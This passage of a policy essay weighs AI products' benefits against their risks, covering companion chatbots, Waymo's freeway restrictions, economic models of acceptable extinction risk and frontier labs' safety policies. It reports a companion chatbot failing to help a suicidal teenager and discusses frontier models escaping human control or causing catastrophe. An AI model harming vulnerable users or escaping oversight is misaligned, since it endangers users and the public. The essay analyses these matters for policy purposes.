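General-purpose image generators are treated differently from nudification apps because most of what they make is harmless. The EU lets companies sell these generators if they have adequate technical safeguards against making the images those apps produce, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). A product that can make such images can therefore be banned or only required to have safeguards, depending on what else it is good for, and to that extent its worth matters,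 even though nobody has to measure it.

A day after the EU's ban on AI nudification began, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026).

### Companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or fictional character and continues the relationship across conversations. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after forming a romantic and sexual attachment to one on Character.AI. When he told it that he was struggling, it did not give him the help he needed, according to *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet from Children Now, the charity that sponsored California's toy law. His mother sued the company, alleging among other things that the chatbot's design was addictive. Other families brought similar cases.

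In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the lawsuits, so no court decided in those cases whether a chatbot had caused a death. The company, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October (Futurism, 2026: *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

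Character.AI's service has not closed, and a company can also fail because it earns too little, so the bankruptcy is not clearly a case of strict liability closing a harmful novelty. In early December a buyer bid more than $32 million for the platform at auction, subject to court approval. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI, 2026) says that the service will continue but that the buyer will not receive the accounts and data of under-18s.

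States have mostly regulated companion chatbots instead of banning them, and adults can still talk to them as much as they like. New York requires companies to look for signs that a user is suicidal. Governor Hochul said that young people who turn to AI for friendship without adequate safety standards may be at risk of "poor social development and dire outcomes", according to WSHU (2025). California requires companies to tell minors that the companion is artificial, and in September 2026 it further limited teenagers' conversations with chatbots, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

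There is reasonable evidence that some adults benefit from AI companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that people felt less lonely after talking to one. The effect was about as large as talking to another person and larger than watching online videos, and it seemed to come mainly from feeling heard.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports on a four-week study of 981 adults who used ChatGPT. At the end, those who used it most each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they spent less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different voices and topics, but not to different amounts of use, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more.

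Both findings can be true, because a conversation may cheer someone up for the evening but keep them from making friends if it is repeated every evening for a year. Neither study provides much evidence about suicidal 14-year-olds. Adults could improve on average while a few young users are greatly harmed, and the lawsuits concern those young users.

The research makes it hard to dismiss companion chatbots as novelties. When the company behind Replika, another companion app, abruptly removed erotic role-play in 2023, many users described something like grief. A regulator that shut down such a service would have to take that distress into account. But the distress is also evidence of the dependence that worries regulators, so users' attachment can count both for and against the product.

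### A safer driver on a closed road

Waymo has the strongest evidence of benefit of the four cases. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself and has an interest in the result, but it must report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check part of the count.

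On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a closed construction zone, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Carscoops (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one of which still had no fix.

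Restricting Waymo's cars because of a fault can be reasonable even though they crash much less often than human drivers. The 82% figure compares the cars with human drivers, but a decision about a fault has to compare the cars with the fault to the same cars without it. Suppose that human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance and that Waymo's cars have 180, ten of them because the software misreads road closures. The cars prevent 820 crashes with the fault and would prevent 830 without it. Preventing 820 crashes is a good reason to allow driverless cars, but it doesn't justify accepting the other ten if Waymo can prevent them at reasonable cost.

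Who is in danger also matters. Road workers and police officers behind a barrier rely on drivers to stay out, and they get nothing from the passenger's trip. Waymo's good record on other streets does not make them safer there. Because every car in a fleet runs much the same software, a single fault can send many cars through the same barrier, whereas one human driver's mistake is usually not repeated by others.

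None of this shows that a ban is the best remedy while Waymo works on a fix. If passengers go back to human drivers, freeway driving that would have led to 18 injury crashes in Waymo's cars would lead to 100. The fault would have to cause more than 82 extra injury crashes over that distance before a ban reduced the total. Nothing reported about the closures suggests that the fault is that dangerous.

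However, the 82% may not hold on freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its miles were probably on slower roads. The figure is also an average for all injury crashes, which makes it a poor guide to the rare crash in which a car hits a road crew at 65 miles an hour. California did not know how large the danger was, and it restricted the cars only on the type of road where the failure had happened. The restriction seems defensible for a few weeks but would be harder to defend for a year, especially if Waymo had fixed the fault and freeway data showed a similar safety gain.

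### Did low worth play a part?

Officials understandably prefer to talk about harm. A recording of a toy explaining where to find knives is good evidence in a hearing, but an official who called the toy worthless would be judging what other people enjoy, and would have to explain why the parents who paid $120 for it were wrong.

Still, the products' worth may have influenced how far the authorities went. Neither the toy tests nor the freeway incidents involved a reported injury, but the toys were banned from sale in two states for four or five years, while Waymo lost access to one type of road. If legislators thought children would miss very little, they would have had little reason to object to a long ban, and the 39 to 0 vote suggests that few saw much to lose.

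Other factors could also explain the difference in treatment. The toys' users are small children, and the toymakers had almost nothing comparable to Waymo's years of crash data. California could limit its ban to particular roads because Waymo's failure was tied to them, whereas a chatbot's conversation can go wrong anywhere. And the state already licensed driverless cars, so its officials could restrict them without a new law. With so many differences, nobody can tell how much the products' worth affected their treatment.

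Amazon's decision is more informative because it comes closer to holding worth constant. AI companions for adults and children provide much the same conversation and company, but Amazon removed only the children's. The age of the person exposed was the deciding factor both here and in the treatment of Character.AI's users.

If nobody studies a product's benefits during a temporary ban, it will be harder to decide whether to allow the product when the ban ends. Some chatbot toys might help a child who is learning a language or who finds other children difficult, while others might offer only what a picture book does better. New York has set up a task force to study the toys during its five-year ban, but the sponsor's description of its work mentions only the risks.

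## Can the benefits of a frontier model justify a risk of catastrophe?

A talking toy or a driverless car can harm its users and people nearby. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, might endanger everyone, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Its possible benefits are also enormous, from much faster economic growth to cures for most diseases. Economists and philosophers have calculated how large a risk of human extinction such benefits could justify, and their answers range from nearly zero to 97%. At least one company that builds these models now also says it weighs catastrophic risks against benefits.

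### What is a tenfold rise in consumption worth?

Suppose that developing a powerful AI would either kill everyone at once or make everyone permanently richer. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats this choice as a gamble. Let *u* be a person's wellbeing in a year, with death counting as zero, and let *δ* be the probability of extinction. The gamble is worth taking if

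(1 − *δ*) × *u*(after) > *u*(before),

so the largest acceptable risk is

1 − *u*(before) ÷ *u*(after).

The answer depends on how much better life gets as people get richer. Jones starts with the average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. The calculation also depends on "risk aversion", which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At 2 or 3, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

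If current consumption is 1 and AI raises it to 10, Jones's formulas give these results:

| Risk aversion | Wellbeing at consumption *c* | Before | After | Largest acceptable risk | If consumption became infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 6 | 8.30 | 28% | Any risk short of certainty |
| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 6 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 6 | 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

At a risk aversion of 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the wellbeing that money could provide. Becoming ten times richer would add 15% to that wellbeing, while extinction would eliminate it. Even infinite wealth would justify hardly any more risk than a tenfold increase would. Jones finds the logarithmic result for infinite wealth unappealing, and economists often assume a higher risk aversion partly to avoid such conclusions.

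All three percentages take a value of life estimated from how people respond to small risks and apply it to much larger ones. A 13% chance of death is 1,300 times as large as a 1 in 10,000 chance, but few people would accept it for 1,300 times as much money.

### What happens if people would get richer anyway?

The calculation above assumes that consumption jumps overnight and would otherwise never change. Jones's own model compares economic growth of 10% a year with AI to 2% a year without it. The largest acceptable risk is then 35% when risk aversion is close to 1, 4.9% when it is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3.

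The last two figures are lower than those in the table because ordinary growth would eventually make people rich too, and AI would only get them there sooner. The same effect appears in the simple version, where the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 2 falls from 13% to 6% if consumption would have doubled without AI. The logarithmic figure is higher than in the table because growth continues past a tenfold rise, and each further doubling is worth as much as the last. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends Jones's work by adding growth that would happen without AI and the option of a pause. In 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and found cases where pausing was the best choice.

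Jones also considers an AI that carries a risk of extinction each year people use it. Suppose it raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Since a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, the risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so using the AI for another year is worthwhile. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, and people should switch the AI off immediately.

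If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, people should stop using AI once they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their consumption. Under logarithmic utility this takes 40 years, by which time they are 55 times richer and have run a total risk of 33%. At a risk aversion of 2 it takes four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. Jones admits that he made up the yearly risks of 1% and 2%. That is a serious problem for using the model to set policy, because nobody can currently tell these two risks apart, and under logarithmic utility people should use AI for 40 years at the lower risk and not at all at the higher one.

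### Longer lives justify more risk than greater wealth

The acceptable risk rises sharply if AI also helps people live longer. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With 10% growth as well, the largest acceptable risks become 57%, 29% and 26.5% for risk aversions of about 1, 2 and 3.

Extra wealth brings less and less wellbeing, but an extra year of life is as good as the year that extinction would take away. Jones gives later years less weight, so doubling a lifespan makes it worth about a third more, not twice as much. Someone whose life would become a third more valuable could accept a risk of

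1 − 1 ÷ 1.33 = 25%.

Nearly all of the 29% and the 26.5% therefore comes from longer life. The type of benefit matters as well as the amount. Unless utility is close to logarithmic, an AI that made everyone rich and very well entertained could justify only a small risk of extinction, while an AI that cured ageing might justify a large risk.

If a specialised biology model could provide most of the cures with much less risk, those cures shouldn't count as a reason to build a riskier general-purpose model.

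### Is superintelligence like risky surgery?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the risk of extinction from AI, bases his case for accepting that risk almost entirely on the prospect of longer lives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares developing AI far more capable than people to surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically.

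He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching it at a risk *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. With a more modest gain, from 40 remaining years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk could also represent the share of people superintelligence is expected to kill. The formula therefore treats a 96% chance that everyone dies as equal to a certainty that 96% of people die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Hansson's example of the repairman and the gas leak raises the same difficulty.

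Bostrom also considers people who value each additional year less than the last. This makes them more cautious, but he finds that it does not radically change the results. Their alternatives to launching immediately matter much more.

### How much does the option of waiting change?

The 97% limit assumes that the only alternative is never to build superintelligence. Jones acknowledges that his model also leaves out the possibility of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. Bostrom includes it. Let *m*₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying now (1 in 40), *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch (1 in 1,400) and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk of extinction. On his formula, people should wait as long as that risk is above

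(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*).

In each year of waiting, about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit, but those still alive face a safer launch. If launching today carries a 50% risk, the formula gives the following delays.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

So someone who would accept a 97% risk if the alternative were never building superintelligence should accept only about 3% if research can halve the risk every year. The top row is harder to believe. It implies that we should accept about a 50% chance of killing everyone because research is too slow to improve the odds before most people now alive have died.

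In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after the first suitable system exists, when researchers can study it directly. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. But he warns that a badly designed pause could push development towards less scrupulous companies or countries, or become permanent. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters and researchers, wants a considerably longer wait, with superintelligence delayed until 2040.

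The value of waiting depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how far a regulator could limit both the risk and the delay without knowing how productive the research is. The paper's example uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that development at full speed would carry a 75% risk of humans permanently losing control of AI. It allows a delay of up to 12 months, about the time a rival country might need to catch up.

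In Gan's preferred plan, a company first spends all its computing power on safety research, then follows its original development schedule. The delay sacrifices little because the company's computing power quadruples every year. After a year, work that would have taken half its computers takes only an eighth, so it can use many of the others for more safety research. Even if that research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the risk falls from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

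If losing control meant extinction, the risk without the plan would be far higher than a tenfold rise in consumption could justify. The plan would cut it to about the level that such a rise would justify at a risk aversion of 3. The 75% is a judgement rather than a measurement, but the comparison would favour the delay even if the starting risk were much lower. As with Waymo's cars, a company should still reduce a risk when it reasonably can, even if the benefits justify it.

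*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates how much it is worth spending to reduce the danger. At the value Jones uses for a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's economic output per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, that could justify spending 5% of national income a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of his scenarios, it is worth spending at least 1%, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

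### Who is missing from the calculation?

Bostrom counts only people alive today and leaves the interests of later generations to future work. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. In Jones's model, if later years count almost as much as the present and AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, even in exchange for infinite wealth.

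But when AI also halves the death rate, counting the future more heavily has the opposite effect, and the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Jones assumes a constant birth rate, so longer lives lead to an ever larger population. He gets 50% in a simpler case where a fixed number of people are born each year and live twice as long, but the population still doubles. If the Earth could support only a certain number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births. The total number of years lived would then stay the same, and this reason for accepting a high risk would disappear.

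People can take extinction seriously without giving great weight to distant generations. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that a democratic government can't base its policy on concern for those generations, because that would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

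Another objection is that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, but Bostrom's calculation is no evidence against it, because it measures years and quality of life rather than what people say they want.

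A majority vote would not fully solve the problem, since a catastrophe would also kill the minority who voted against taking the risk. A patient can refuse surgery even if everyone else on the ward votes for it. Bostrom could reply that people who want superintelligence for their own survival can't get it alone, and that refusing it also imposes something on them. Each side would be imposing a risk of death on the other, which makes this harder than the cases of bystanders under the flight path or next to the factory.

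People with fewer years left to live would also want an earlier launch. Under Bostrom's formula, if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, someone with ten years left should want a launch as soon as the risk falls to 48%, while someone with 70 years left should wait until it falls to 11%. If the risk starts at 50%, the first person would wait about four months and the second about 14 years.

Income makes a similar difference. With a risk aversion of 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American could accept a 26% risk for a tenfold rise in consumption, while one who consumes twice the average could accept only 6%. This would be a good reason to give poor people's views more weight, provided that they got the money. If half the population became ten times richer and the other half got nothing, the acceptable risk for society would fall from 13% to 7%, and for the people who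 got nothing it would be zero.

### From fixed limits to a comparison with benefits

A few companies currently make most of the decisions about whether a frontier model's benefits justify a risk of catastrophe, and no government or electorate makes them. The companies' safety policies set out when they will train or release a model.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, originally set itself a fixed limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". That promise did not depend on what other companies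 did and made no exception for especially useful models.

The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says the aim is to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". In regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must assess the overall risk and explain why it believes the benefits to the world do or do not justify it. The company is thus applying to itself something close to the net-benefit test from the first section.

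The policy still has fixed limits in the form of capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science education make a biological weapon. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do and, separately, what the whole industry ought to do. Under the industry recommendations, developers would often have to make a strong argument that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard unilaterally.

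When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and the company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards by itself. For example, its models had passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

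These are real difficulties, but the new policy doesn't make the first any easier to deal with. A company that can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold will also struggle to say how large a benefit would outweigh the risk. With a fixed threshold, the company can at least treat a model as having crossed it when in doubt, as Anthropic did with its biological safeguards. It is less clear what caution requires when both the risk and the benefit are uncertain.

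In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's policy change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. He regards flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, but this is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

Anthropic issued Risk Reports in February and August 2026, both cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in certain circumstances. In February the company said its models did not yet require outside review, although it was running trials. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, gained the power in April to request a review and approve the reviewers.

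Anthropic wants reviewers who know AI safety research well, have no major conflicts of interest and can see all or nearly all of the report. These criteria should help reviewers find mistakes in the company's risk estimates, but don't prepare them to judge the benefits, the half of the comparison that the company has the strongest commercial reason to exaggerate. The criteria also give no role to people who would bear the risk without buying the product.

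Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework resembles HSE's framework. Meta said that it would stop developing a model that reached its "critical" threshold if the company could not reduce the risk, and that below this threshold it would weigh risks against benefits. But it defined the threshold by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a very dangerous model might stay below the threshold if another company's model could enable the same catastrophe.

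The 2025 versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks relied mainly on capability thresholds and the safeguards each threshold triggered. Both also took competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would first have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to acknowledge the change publicly. Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the framework's protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

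### Can a model's best uses excuse its worst?

A company that compares the benefits and risks of a whole general-purpose model will probably add up the benefits of everything the model does. Suppose the model's medical and scientific uses are worth $10 billion a year and cause $1 billion of expected harm, while its novelty uses are worth $100 million and cause $400 million of expected harm, perhaps because they make the model available to many more people who might misuse it.

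The model as a whole produces $10.1 billion in benefits and $1.4 billion in harm, so it easily passes a cost-benefit test, with a net gain of $8.7 billion. Without the novelty uses, the net gain would be $9 billion. The medical benefits hide the $300 million net loss from the novelty uses, and they would also hide a much larger loss.

The remedy is to assess how much each use adds to the benefit and to the risk. Instead of banning the novelty uses, the company might offer them through a weaker model, or restrict the most dangerous capabilities to users it has vetted.

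Some risks, however, do not change when a use is dropped. If the main danger is that spies will steal the model or that it will escape control during training, that danger exists whether or not anyone later uses the model to write limericks. The limericks then add a small benefit at no extra risk. That benefit can be counted, but it can't be the reason for creating the danger in the first place. A fair comparison would assign the shared risk to the decision to build the model, weigh it against all the benefits that depend on building it, and judge separately any risk that a particular use adds.

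Building a new frontier model may add less benefit than it seems. If last year's model can already read scans and entertain people almost as well, only the improvement counts in favour of the new one. A company that credited each new model with everything it could do would be using the same benefits repeatedly to justify new risks.

### What if every company points to the others?

Marginal risk, the risk that one system adds to what would exist without it, is often a sensible measure. If a public library already has instructions for doing something dangerous, a chatbot that repeats them may add very little danger. Anthropic's case for giving up its fixed limit is also based on what one company can change. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes in its policy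 that this situation has not yet arisen.

The argument may well be right for a particular company at a particular time. The trouble is that every company can make it, including the careless ones. Suppose that five companies each create an independent 2% risk of extinction. Together they create a risk of

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

If one company withdrew, the total risk of catastrophe would fall by less than two percentage points. Each company can therefore say that its own contribution is well below the 8% risk that a tenfold rise in consumption would justify at a risk aversion of 3, even though the total is above 8%. The same problem arose with products that each posed too little risk to regulate but whose combined risk was too high.

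The problem is worse if the dangers overlap. Suppose any one of the five companies' models is enough to help a terrorist build a weapon. As long as the other four are available without safeguards, adding safeguards to the fifth achieves nothing, so each company can correctly say that its marginal risk is zero. All five could then release their models without safeguards, and no company would be responsible for the danger.

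A company that counts only the danger it adds should at least count benefits the same way. If rivals would create 90% of the danger anyway, they would probably provide much of the benefit too. Suppose a model offers $100 billion of benefits, of which $90 billion would be available from other companies. The model adds only $10 billion, so comparing the full $100 billion with only the added danger overstates its benefit tenfold.

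Another partial remedy is to measure a model's risk against a fixed baseline. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological weapon depends on what a well-funded team could do with its model that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. For the comparison, Anthropic suggests imagining a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023. Under that definition, a dangerous capability does not become acceptable because several companies now sell it.

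Companies can also make promises that depend on each other. Anthropic has committed to following its industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Such promises remove the excuse that restraint would only help rivals, but only if the companies can check on one another. Anthropic says the best solution would be for independent bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

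Such a body would have to limit the risk from all the companies together. Gan describes an AI Futures Project proposal to cap each company's risk, for example at 1% a month. Over 18 months of rapid development, one company at that cap would create a total risk of about 16%, and five would create a total risk of about 59% if their risks were independent.

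## How can a claimed benefit be checked?

US agencies must describe the benefits they expect from high-impact AI, and Anthropic compares the benefits of its models with their risks in its Risk Reports. Both depend on an estimate of the benefit, which often comes from someone who wants the project to go ahead. Researchers can test such estimates by randomly choosing who gets to use AI, by asking users how much money they would accept to give it up, or by studying surveys and work records. The results sometimes conflict on whether there is any benefit.

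### What a benefit claim should specify

The claim that software "helps doctors find cancer" is too vague to test. The maker of product B, the screening aid, would first have to name the outcome it improves. Patients want to avoid dying of cancer, and finding more tumours does not always help with that, because some would never have caused harm. The maker should also say who gains. If B halves the time doctors spend on each scan, the hospital saves money, but patients benefit only if doctors use the time saved well.

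The maker must then choose a comparison, such as no screening, one doctor or two doctors, and B will look best against no screening. The maker should give the size of the benefit as a range and say how long it expects the benefit to last, since both B and the alternatives will change. It should also explain why the benefit requires AI. If a hospital could save as many lives by reminding patients about missed appointments, B's benefit would be a poor reason to accept its ten deaths a year.

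### Products that do not work

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, argues that many AI systems already in use do not work, and that critics often assume they do. People may debate whether predicting criminality from faces is fair, for example, even though there is no good reason to think that faces reveal it. The paper also describes engineering mistakes, failures that appear only after release, and false or exaggerated claims by sellers. AI has become far more capable since 2022, so fewer products now fail because the task is too hard, but sellers can still exaggerate what any product does.

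The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought several cases over claims about what AI products can do. Workado advertised a tool that it said could recognise AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, the figure was 53% on general text, barely better than chance. In 2024, the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle. The FTC also accused Evolv, which sold AI weapon scanners to schools, of misleading customers about what the scanners could detect.

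Evolv's case shows that a worthy purpose does not guarantee a benefit. Protecting schoolchildren is among the most valuable aims a product can have, but a scanner that misses knives does little to achieve it and may lead a school to relax other precautions.

### Controlled trials

A randomised controlled trial assigns the AI at random to one group and not to another. The groups should otherwise be similar, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI.

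*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each of 246 tasks, the researchers tossed a simulated coin to decide whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economists had predicted a time saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

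The programmers had to define each task before the coin toss. Some earlier studies instead counted lines of code or changes submitted, which AI can raise without increasing the amount of useful work done.

The slowdown applies to experienced programmers working on large, familiar projects with the tools of early 2025, and Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is useless elsewhere. The more lasting lesson is that self-reports can be wrong even about the direction of an effect, as they were when these programmers judged work they had just done.

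METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for returning programmers and by 4% for new recruits. Neither estimate rules out a small slowdown. For the returning programmers, the plausible range runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

The trial's main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that some refused to take part for this reason, although lower pay may also have deterred people. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most, and METR thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low.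 A trial of any popular tool could have the same problem.

One way around this problem is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This comparison measures the benefit a new model adds over an old one, which is what a company should count when deciding whether to release it. It can't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI.

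Medical researchers have run much larger trials. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) randomly divided women attending a public breast screening programme into two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

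The first results covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. False alarms were equally common in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in a later analysis, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0, an increase of 29%, and that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

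Because some of the extra cancers may have been harmless, the researchers also counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which the earlier screening may have missed. These were 12% rarer in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the comparison to test whether AI was no worse, and the result met that standard. The share of all cancers that screening caught was also 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, without more healthy women being wrongly recalled.

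MASAI is good evidence that AI can save radiologists a lot of work without making screening worse, and probably while making it better. It doesn't show how many lives AI saves, because measuring that would take many more years of follow-up. B's maker claims that B prevents 100 deaths a year, so it would need evidence that even MASAI hasn't provided.

By the time that evidence arrived, B's software would have changed. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, up from 87.1%, but was no better at flagging interval cancers. The comparison used past scans, which is much quicker than running a new trial. A regulator could ask for such a test with every update and require a new trial only after a major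 change.

### How much would people take to give it up?

No trial can directly measure how much pleasure a chatbot gives. Economists instead estimate consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. For a free product, they can ask how much money a user would accept to go without it.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 2,000 American users in March 2026. They asked whether each person would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT for a month in exchange for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, they estimated an average value of $124.50 a month. With about 115 million adult users, the total is

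$124.50 × 12 × 115 million ≈ $172 billion a year.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion, up from $116 billion in July 2025 by the same method. The value per user, however, had fallen slightly since March.

Users' valuations vary widely around the average. Half would give up AI for a month for about $11.40, while 12% refused even $500. If everyone valued AI at $11.40 a month, the total would be only about $16 billion, so most of the estimated benefit goes to a minority. The offers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they could really lose access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also capped each person's value at $500, which may make their total too low.

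A company can't use these figures to show that its own chatbot is valuable, because the question was about losing every AI tool at once. If product A, the novelty chatbot, disappeared, its users could switch to another chatbot and might lose very little. The estimate also leaves out harm to other people, and it counts a dependent user's reluctance to stop as a benefit.

People may also pay to keep a product they wish did not exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) studied this with more than 1,000 American college students and real payments. TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to leave the platform for four weeks while everyone else stayed. But they would have paid an average of $24 for all participating students at their university, themselves included, to leave together.

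The two answers are consistent if being left out is costly. Let *S* be what a user gains by staying while others stay, *M* what she gains from the product's existence, and *L* what she would lose by being left out. Then

*S* = *M* + *L*,

so *L* = $55 − (−$24) = $79. On average, TikTok makes its users $24 worse off, but leaving alone would make them $79 worse off, so they stay.

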